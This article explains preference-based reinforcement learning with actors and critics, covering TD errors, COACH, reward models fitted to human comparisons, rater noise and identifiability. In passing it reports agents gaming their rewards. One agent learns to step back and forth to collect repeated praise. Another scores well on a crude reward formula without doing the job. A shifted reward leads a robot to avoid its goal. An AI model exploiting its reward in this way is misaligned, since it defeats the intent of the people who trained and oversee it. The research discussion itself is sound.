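# Learning from Human Preferences in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning

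## Actors, critics and rewards learned from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In most textbook problems, a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. Learning from human preferences replaces that rule with people's judgements. People pick the better of two behaviours, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on that network's scores. Researchers developed the method on games and simulated robots, and AI companies later adopted it for language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The agent often learns with an actor-critic method, which trains an actor that chooses what to do alongside a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come.

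### States, actions and predictions

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s (such as a camera image or the text written so far), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The actor is the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, which normally gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s.

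The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. This sum usually weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

Two functions describe how good a situation is under a given policy π. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines them the same way as older textbooks. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π throughout. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not that action follows π, and then follows π after that. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one in s.

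The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In a state with two actions whose Q-values are 5 and 1, a policy that picks each half the time has V = 3, so the advantages are +2 and −2. If the policy shifts to picking the better action 90% of the time, V rises to 4.6 and the advantages become +0.4 and −3.6. The better action's advantage shrinks because V has risen, while its Q-value is still 5.

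Nobody gives the agent V. The critic has to learn it from experience, and it does so by comparing its prediction before a step with what it can predict one step later. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new state. Suppose the critic predicted 2 for the old state, the step brought a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the critic predicts 3 for the new state. Then δ = 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7. Things went better than the critic expected.

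The critic and the actor both use this error of 1.7. The critic uses it to correct its prediction, moving V(s) part of the way from 2 towards 3.7; with a learning rate of 0.1, the new prediction is 2.17. The actor uses it to evaluate the action. Because the error is positive, the actor changes its parameters, by an amount proportional to 1.7, to make that action more likely in that state. Had the reward been −2, the error would have been −1.3, and the action would have become less likely.

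An actor can learn without a critic by waiting until an episode ends and reinforcing every action according to the total return. This is slow because the return also reflects chance events in the rest of the episode. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the return removes much of this noise. If the critic's values are exactly right for the current policy, the TD error equals the advantage on average. In practice the values are only approximate, and their errors affect the actor's updates.

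### Old experience and the size of a step

Actor-critic algorithms differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm updates the policy using only data from the current policy or a very recent version of it, then discards that data. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the actions of other policies, including much older versions of its own. It stores past steps in a large replay buffer as records of the form (state, action, reward, next state) and draws random batches from it, so each environment step can be used in many updates. The stored rewards are fixed numbers, so they become outdated if the reward rule changes.

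They also differ in how they stop a single update from wrecking the policy. For this one needs a measure of how far a policy has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

If an old policy Q chooses left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy P chooses left with probability 0.8, the divergence is 0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4), or about 0.19. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives about 0.22. The measure is especially sensitive to the new policy taking actions to which the old one gave almost no probability, because these make the ratio inside the logarithm very large.

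Four algorithms come up again and again in work on learned rewards:

- A2C (advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of the environment in parallel and updates the actor on-policy, weighting each action by its estimated advantage.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is an on-policy method that allows each update to move the policy only a set KL divergence from where it was.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar restraint more cheaply, by removing the incentive to push an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a small ratio.
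- SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy method with a replay buffer and a critic for the Q-function, and it pays the actor a bonus for keeping its choices random.

### Where the reward comes from

All of these methods take the reward r as given. That is reasonable for a board game, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what that formula should be. A simple approximation often produces an agent that scores well on the formula but does not do the job. Sometimes the designer can't describe the goal at the level where the reward is needed. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind, where the designer knows what the swarm should do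 but not what each robot should be rewarded for.

An alternative is to show the agent what to do, but a person cannot easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body should move. The same person may still recognise good movement on sight, and learning from human judgement relies on this ability. The judgement can enter the algorithm at different places, and the place determines how much of a person's time the training takes.

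### A person as the reward

The most literal approach is to let a person supply the reward, r. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues did this in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), using a simulated artificial arm driven by electrical muscle signals recorded from one able-bodied subject. They did so because an amputee may have a goal, such as zipping up a new backpack, but no way to express it as control parameters. The trainer watched the arm with its target position drawn over it and pressed a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Without a key press, the reward was zero, apart from a quickly fading trace of the last reward given.

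The rest of the system was a regular actor-critic, in which the critic learned to predict future key presses and the actor adjusted the elbow and wrist speeds every 5 milliseconds of recorded data. After 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of interaction from the trainer, the arm followed its targets for most of a test recording from a different day.

The task is small, and the approach assumes that the reward is fixed, whereas people get tired or stop praising what they have come to expect. Pilarski and colleagues warned that prolonged inconsistency would raise the TD error, which in their algorithm makes the actor's choices more random and can make a good policy worse. If a trainer praises every step towards a goal, an agent that maximises praise can also learn to step back and forth to collect it repeatedly.

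### A person as the critic

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argued that this misinterprets people's feedback. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal without walking on certain cells. The workers learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode every dog took the same "alright" route. The workers' feedback on the first step of that route depended on how their dog had behaved before. On a scale from −50 to 50, it averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

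Unlike a reward function, an advantage can change in size and even sign with the current policy, as the two-action example showed. So the method that came out of this work, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), drops the critic and replaces the TD error with the trainer's feedback. In policy gradient methods, the actor's update needs a signal whose average is Q(s, a) minus anything that doesn't depend on the action. Feedback equal to the advantage meets this requirement, and the policy then converges to a local optimum. Fading praise is no longer a problem either, because an action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it.

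One of COACH's co-authors used it to train a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

The dog experiment supports the premise only in part. An agent that always takes the "alright" route should get an advantage of zero for taking it again, but the workers gave those dogs −18.3 on average. People's feedback therefore depends on the policy but isn't the advantage. Later work also weakened the guarantee. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the trainer's feedback describes the reward, the policy or the advantage, and proved convergence in all three cases for a modified version, E-COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*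 (2019) extended the original idea to neural networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

### A person as the source of a reward model

In both approaches, the agent learns only while a person is watching. Fitting a model to human answers gets around this limit, because the model can then evaluate the agent's behavior in the person's place.

Two papers from 2012 contained most of the elements of learning from human preferences. In one, Akrour and colleagues had the agent demonstrate one complete run at a time, and the expert said only whether it beat the best run so far. The algorithm used these rankings to fit a score for runs, a weighted sum of the time the agent spent in each type of sensor and motor state, and used that score to choose what to demonstrate next. On two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug, it needed about 15 demonstrations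 to match a method that started from an expert's own example.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed the expert pairs of short clips instead, often ten steps long. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. They inferred that policy directly, without fitting a general reward or using reinforcement learning. Choosing the questions well made a large difference on some tasks. In their version of the car problem, it took more than 500 random questions to do as well as 50 selected ones. In both papers a program simulated the expert, so neither result is much evidence about real people.

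Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips, took answers from actual people, and replaced the hand-built features with a neural network that gives a reward to each step. They trained the network using the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference in total reward between two clips into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm (A2C for Atari games, TRPO for simulated robots) then trains on the predicted reward as if it came from the environment.

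The reward model greatly reduced the human time needed for the Atari games. A training run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A person watching the whole run, as the trainers of the artificial arm and the wheeled robot did, would need 23 working weeks of 40 hours. The raters instead spent roughly five hours answering about 5,500 questions, each on two clips of 25 steps. The clips contained some 275,000 steps, or around half a percent of the run. The reward model scored the rest, which meant extrapolating to behaviour that no person had seen.

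### The whole loop

Put together, preference-based training with an actor and a critic runs as follows.

1. Act: the current policy runs in its environment, and the system records what it does.
2. Compare: the system cuts pairs of short segments from the recordings, and a rater says which of the two is better.
3. Fit: the reward model changes its parameters so that its scores agree with the answers collected so far.
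4. Train the critic: the reward model scores each step of the agent's experience, and the critic learns to predict the discounted sum of those scores.
5. Train the actor: the policy shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic predicted.
6. Repeat: the changed policy produces new behaviour, and the raters judge some of that too.

The person's answers reach the actor only through the reward model and then the critic, and so do mistakes in the reward model's scores. In the worked example above, suppose the true reward for the step was −1 but the reward model scored it as 1. The correct TD error would have been −0.3, which would have mildly discouraged the action. Instead, the actor receives 1.7 and takes the bad action more often.

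The steps can run at the same time. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the agent keeps playing while raters answer and the reward model retrains in the background, so the reward changes while the actor and critic are still learning from it. The researchers wanted algorithms that could handle these changes, so they preferred policy-gradient methods, such as A2C and TRPO.

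## Collecting comparisons and the noise in them

### What a rater sees and can answer

In the game and robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered with an arrow key. Left and right selected a clip, up meant a tie, and down meant "can't tell". The system stored a choice as a probability of 1 for the preferred clip and a tie as one half for each, and discarded pairs the rater could not compare. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer.

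The raters were contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Two clips usually start from different situations, so a rater might favour an agent just because it has more lives left or is on a later level. Christiano and colleagues asked the raters to ignore this and judge only what happened in the clip. They gave more exact rules for the robots. For a one-legged hopping robot, raters were to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. The written instructions therefore defined much of the task that the reward model learned.

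With language models, the rater usually compares two replies to the same prompt. This removes the problem of unequal starting situations, but the rater has to combine accuracy, tone and usefulness into a single judgment.

Some researchers have tried other formats. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have each user label single segments as good or bad. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) let a rater give any number between 0 and 1 to show how much better one clip is than the other. Agents trained on these graded answers collected more reward on simulated robot tasks than agents trained on plain choices. But a program calculated the grades, and it used the winning clip's reward rather than the difference between the two clips' rewards. Two excellent clips of nearly equal quality would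 therefore get a grade close to 1. The experiment is weak evidence that grades from people would help.

### Why comparisons, and how long the clips should be

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested whether comparisons make the reward model easier to fit, by training it instead to predict each clip's exact total reward, which a program supplied. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the scores contained no human inconsistency. The size of the rewards varies a lot, which probably made them hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers limited each reward to between −1 and 1, neither format was consistently better.

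The drawback of comparisons is that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour this way.

Longer clips make each answer more informative but provide less information per frame, because one answer covers all the frames and doesn't indicate which of them mattered. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, while beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames would have taken many more comparisons to reach the same results. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and the researchers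 suspected that short clips of this game confuse people.

The best segment length varies with the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) shortened segments from 200 steps to 25 on four tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, using a program as the rater. The walking score fell from 961.5 to 873.5, but the flipping score rose, and the average over the four tasks hardly changed.

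### Choosing the pairs

The system also has to choose which pairs to show the rater. The simplest method, uniform sampling, picks them at random. Most alternatives first draw a larger random batch and then keep the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, this batch has ten times as many pairs as the rater will see. Researchers usually measure the uncertainty of the predictions in one of two ways.

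- Disagreement: the system trains several reward models, often three, that differ in their starting parameters or in the sample of answers they learn from. Each one predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first clip, and the system keeps the pairs for which these predictions vary most.
- Entropy: a single reward model predicts a probability p, and the system keeps the pairs with the highest value of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, so the rule favours pairs near the decision boundary, where the model could go either way.

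These rules can choose different pairs. Suppose three reward models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5 each for another. Both averages are 0.5, so a single model predicting the average would give both pairs the same entropy. Selecting by disagreement would choose only the first pair, because the models agree on the second. They may have correctly learned that the second pair's clips are equally good, in which case another answer would add little.

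A more principled rule would calculate how much the model is expected to learn from an answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this information-gain approach as the best available for reward models with few parameters. The approach is hard to apply to neural networks because it requires sampling from a probability distribution over all their parameters.

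The evidence that careful selection helps is mixed. When Christiano and colleagues replaced disagreement with random choice, performance improved on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement did no better than uniform sampling and slowed the reward model's updates, so they went back to random pairs. But in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that selecting by disagreement or by entropy beat uniform sampling on a simulated four-legged robot. Choosing pairs to cover as many different states as possible brought no improvement.

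Recent results are still divided on whether selecting pairs to label works better than sampling them at random. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) studies controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead, and its selection methods could outperform random sampling. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selected and random pairs with the same labelling budget and found that random selection was hard to beat. It used online DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model or critic. When a capable model has just written all the candidate replies, a random pair may already be informative, so selection has less room to help.

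### When to ask

At the start of training, the agent acts almost at random and its clips look much alike, so a rater can't convey much by comparing them, as Ibarz and colleagues point out. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores, their agent made no progress from comparisons alone. First training the agent on recordings of an expert's play solved this, and typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. The agent can also explore without any reward before the rater compares any clips.

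Some early comparisons are still necessary, because an agent that trains on an untrained reward model can get stuck in a bad policy. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot comparisons, and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game, from a randomly initialised policy. They then requested comparisons at a falling rate. In the games, the rate was roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), with T in millions of frames, so it halved after 5 million frames and fell to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, to give enough weight to the agent's new behaviour.

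Asking for all the comparisons at the start of training works badly, because the reward model then learns about a beginner's behaviour and has to extrapolate once the agent improves. In the table-tennis game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. How the questions are spread over training seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues tested constant, falling and rising rates of questions with the same total, and saw little difference in most of their tasks.

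### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Off-policy algorithms have an extra difficulty, because the system often draws clips from the whole replay buffer, including behaviour from much earlier in training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. They used PEBBLE, a preference-based system built on SAC, and recorded where the current policy went and which clips the system selected. With both uniform and disagreement-based sampling, most of the clips came from places the policy no longer visited. Answers about these clips might improve the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent choose between its current actions.

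To fix this, they choose pairs at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. They also draw half of the critic's training data from these trajectories, so that the critic is most accurate where the reward model is most accurate. On six simulated locomotion tasks, this approach beat PEBBLE and the later method SURF with the same number of questions. Taking even 20% of the questions from the whole buffer, in the hope of finding high-reward behaviour, reduced performance.

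A program supplied the preference labels in these experiments. Part of the improvement came from cutting each labelled pair into many shorter pairs. Using recent clips helped on its own, but the full benefit also required the change to the critic's data.

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure of elaborate selection rules to beat random choice by much, which is common, to this mismatch, but it can't be the whole reason. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which Hu and colleagues note don't have this mismatch, and selecting clips by disagreement still worsened results on some of their tasks. Ibarz and colleagues also took their clips from the latest round of training. The uncertainty estimates in those systems may have been poor, and Christiano and colleagues called theirs a crude approximation.

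### How often raters agree

Even a well-chosen question is of limited use if the answer is unreliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two options. A separate group, whose answers were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

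Screening the raters doesn't remove the disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, used only raters who had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. On the actual pairs, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task types.

If every pair has one right answer and each rater finds it independently with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73% agreement corresponds to a q of about 84%. The assumption of one right answer is doubtful for language, because two people who disagree about whether a short or a detailed reply is better may both be reporting their preferences correctly.

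### What different kinds of bad answers do to learning

Experiments with real people can't easily isolate one kind of error, so Lee and colleagues wrote simulated teachers that each depart from perfect judgement in one way. They tested these teachers on two walking and two robot-arm tasks, with PEBBLE and a PPO-based version of the earlier method.

| Teacher | How it answers | Effect on learning |
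|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward | Fairly efficient |
| Random | Picks the better clip with a probability that depends on the gap in true reward | Often poor |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Often poor |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough | Better than perfect on the four-legged robot |
| Tying | Answers "equal" if the two totals are close | Better than perfect on the four-legged robot |
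| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | No separate finding |

The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model. If one clip earns 1 more than the other, the teacher picks it 73% of the time, and if it earns 5 more, over 99% of the time. It therefore errs mostly on close pairs, while the mistaken teacher is equally likely to misjudge close and obvious pairs. The short-sighted teacher multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

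A teacher who sometimes calls a tie can be more useful than one who always picks the better clip. The likely reason is that the second teacher gives the same answer whether a clip is slightly better or much better, while a tie trains the reward model to give the two clips similar scores.

Wrong answers were the main problem for both algorithms. Softening the labels, so that the reward model never treats an answer as certain, helped only marginally. Later methods such as RIME instead try to filter out answers that seem wrong.

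### When people contradict the task's reward

Human answers can look much worse than the mistaken teacher's. Yang and colleagues checked human comparisons for two Adroit datasets, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, and found that 60% of the answers contradicted the task's reward in one dataset and 55% in the other. They describe this labelling as exceptionally noisy.

Careless mistakes alone are a poor explanation for disagreement rates above 50%, because a rater who answered at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. Whether chance could explain the excess depends on the number of answers. With 100 answers, 60% is two standard errors above chance and 55% is only one. With 1,000, both are more than three standard errors above it, which is very unlikely to be luck. If chance doesn't explain the excess, something systematically biased the raters against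 the reward.

A rater whose choices disagree with the task's reward may have been judging by a different goal. Ibarz and colleagues treat this as a separate source of error from mislabelling. They found an example in Montezuma's Revenge, where their rater penalised the character's death but the game's score does not. The reward can also depend on things a rater can't see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks.

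Yang and colleagues did not test these possibilities for the pen tasks. They flipped labels at random on a different robot and found that performance dropped as the error rate approached 50%, but this does not show that the pen datasets contain noise. A more direct test would be to have several people label the same pairs. If the labelers agreed with each other but contradicted the reward, a shared criterion would be a better explanation than carelessness.

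Some of the apparent noise in comparisons can come from real differences between people, who may not share a single goal. Kim and colleagues consider users who want different things from the same robot, such as a walking aid. A single reward model tends to fit minority preferences poorly, while a separate model for each user has too little data. Their method alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains that user's labels and refitting each model, mainly to the labels of its assigned users. In simulated locomotion with sparse and noisy labels, the resulting policies served users better overall than either a shared policy or individual ones.

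### Errors that more answers remove, and errors they don't

If a share ε of answers is flipped at random, a true preference probability p appears in the data as ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With 10% flipped, 0.8 becomes 0.74. For any ε below one half, the preference looks weaker but still favors the same option, and more answers make it easier to tell which option that is. If raters are independently right 84% of the time, a majority of five is right about 97% of the time. Most systems ask about each pair only once, so the reward model has to average out errors across similar pairs. When there are few comparisons, there may not be enough similar pairs, which would explain why 10% mistakes did so much harm in B-Pref.

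Asking more people doesn't correct errors that raters share. If most raters favour longer replies, or replies that agree with them, adding raters only measures that preference more precisely. Agreement rates don't reveal the problem either, since a shared bias makes raters agree more.

A rater's condition could also introduce a shared error. Cao and colleagues assumed that tired raters make more mistakes, and those mistakes could be ordinary noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain also biases answers in a particular direction. They suggest that people who work under stress, or read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

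In their model, if a fraction f of the answers comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of preferring one kind of reply by δ, the overall preference for that kind of reply rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, and collecting more answers from the same workforce does not reduce the shift.

Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their answers carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The standard error is then around 7 percentage points, more than twice the shift.

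These numbers are all illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, although the same companies and workers may also do preference labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether answers drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Stable answers would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validation grows with cumulative exposure, but this requires records of individual raters that only the companies and their contractors hold.

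## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

### From summed rewards to a probability

Christiano and colleagues treat raters' choices between clips as the result of a hidden reward function. Training adjusts the estimated reward for each step until the total rewards of two clips predict which one raters choose.

Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person chooses each clip with a probability proportional to the exponential of its sum. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability P of choosing the first clip is

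P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives the second form, which is the logistic function of R₁ − R₂. P therefore depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 2.0 and 1.0 give P = 0.731, and so do sums of 102 and 101. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other. The formula has no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip.

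The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits an answer:

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the rater chose the first clip, the reverse if the rater chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. With P = 0.731, the loss is 0.313 for the first choice, 1.313 for the second, and 0.813 for a tie. The loss for a tie reaches its minimum of 0.693 only when the two sums are equal.

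Training changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to R₁ is P − μ₁, or −0.269 when the rater chose the first clip, so the update raises the first clip's sum and lowers the second's. If P had already been 0.99, the slope would have been only −0.01. The slope is the same for every step's predicted reward within a clip, because each adds equally to the sum. The reward model can learn which steps mattered only from comparisons involving other clips with similar steps.

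### Allowing for careless answers

The formula underestimates how often raters make mistakes on obvious pairs. If the sums differ by 10, it gives the wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the pair. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95. In the example, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.708 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.345.

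This adjustment limits the effect of a wrong label. Without it, a wrong label gives a loss of 10 on a pair whose sums differ by 10, and a loss of 20 on a pair whose sums differ by 20. In both cases, the gradient that reduces the difference is close to its maximum. With the adjustment, the loss from one label cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At a difference of 10, the gradient falls to less than a thousandth of that maximum, so the wrong label has almost no effect on the fit.

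This protection against careless answers also makes the reward model harder to correct. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the correct label has almost no effect, because the procedure treats it like a careless answer.

### Ensembles, held-out answers and the scale of the reward

A neural network can memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning anything that applies to new clips. Christiano and colleagues hold out 1/e of the data (about 37%) to test each network on answers it has not trained on. They also penalise large parameters (L2 regularisation) and adjust the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests memorising, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit the answers well.

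The system computes the reward with an ensemble of networks, the same ones whose disagreement can guide the choice of pairs. It trains each network on a sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. It then normalises each network's output separately and averages the results. Without normalisation, a network whose scores were ten times as spread out as the others' would dominate the average. Averaging reduces the errors that the networks make independently, but not the errors they all learn from the same bad labels. Later systems also use the networks' disagreement to make the agent cautious.

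The system normalizes the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before passing them to the actor-critic algorithm. This is common in reinforcement learning, but here it also sets the rewards' zero point, which comparisons do not determine.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) shows how adding a constant to every reward can destabilize a critic, even though it leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The method fits the Q-function directly to the comparisons and computes the rewards it implies. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a task that never ends, an extra 1 per step raises every Q-value by 100. The implied rewards could keep rising without improving the fit, so the Q-function might never converge. A penalty on the squared rewards prevents this by making the solution unique and keeping the rewards near zero.

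### One score for a whole reply

For language models, the reward model usually gives a whole reply one score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common design, a transformer with an added output layer that calculates the score from the network's representation of the final token. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that reply A is preferred to reply B is the logistic function of r(x, A) − r(x, B). The loss is the same as before, so scores of 2.0 for the preferred reply and 1.0 for the other again give a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

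Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding any number that depends only on the prompt to both scores doesn't change the prediction of which reply is preferred. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for tax advice therefore does not mean the poem is the better reply. This is harmless when the system only has to find the best reply to each prompt, but it makes average scores on different sets of prompts hard to compare.

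### What comparisons leave open

The missing constant can cause bigger problems in tasks where episodes can end early. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, and the reward for each step is −1 on dry ground and −3 in mud. The rewards sum to −2 for a clip of two dry steps and −4 for a clip with one dry and one muddy step. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the sums to 2 and 0, but the difference is still 2, so the predicted probability of choosing the dry clip stays at 0.881. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't distinguish the two reward functions.

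The two rewards lead to opposite behaviour, though. Under the original reward, walking two dry steps to the goal earns −2 and wandering on dry ground for 20 steps earns −20. Under the shifted reward, the direct route earns 2 and wandering earns 20, so the robot should avoid the goal for as long as it can. Normalising the rewards doesn't prevent this. If half the robot's steps were muddy, the average reward would be −2, and subtracting it would produce the same shift.

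If every episode lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best behaviour stays the same. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending gives away information about the goal, not because of the constant. For example, instead of ending an episode when a robot fell over, they gave a penalty that the agent had to learn about. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that the missing constant partly explains why fixed-length tasks are so common in this research. In their own tasks with early endings, the standard method performed extremely badly without a workaround.

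Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function would be undetectable from each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. If people compare clips of behaviour of any length, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof allows comparisons with an empty clip, whose rewards sum to zero. A single step with a reward of 1 would win such a comparison 73.1% of the time, so the reward can be calculated from the win rate. Real raters see clips of equal length, so their answers can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step.

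Comparisons of complete runs from a starting state leave more of the reward function undetermined. One can assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete run, the intermediate terms cancel. If all starting states have the same potential, every run's return shifts by the same amount, so neither the answers to the comparisons nor the best policy changes. This ambiguity is therefore harmless while the agent stays in the same environment. The comparisons also provide no information about the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach, which may matter if it moves from a simulator to a real robot where those steps can happen.

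A rater who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward function than a perfect one. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A perfect rater ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average with a win of 9 and +0.5 with a win of 11, so these rankings can't show which action is better. If the rater errs more often when two outcomes are close in value, the error rate indicates the size of the gap.

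That information is hard to use in practice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would wrongly choose safety over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. No realistic dataset could show the difference, and even a small rate of careless answers would hide it. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. The order of the fitted rewards is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them.

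### Do people add up the reward in a clip?

So far, we have assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. They doubt this, and compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably choose the second.

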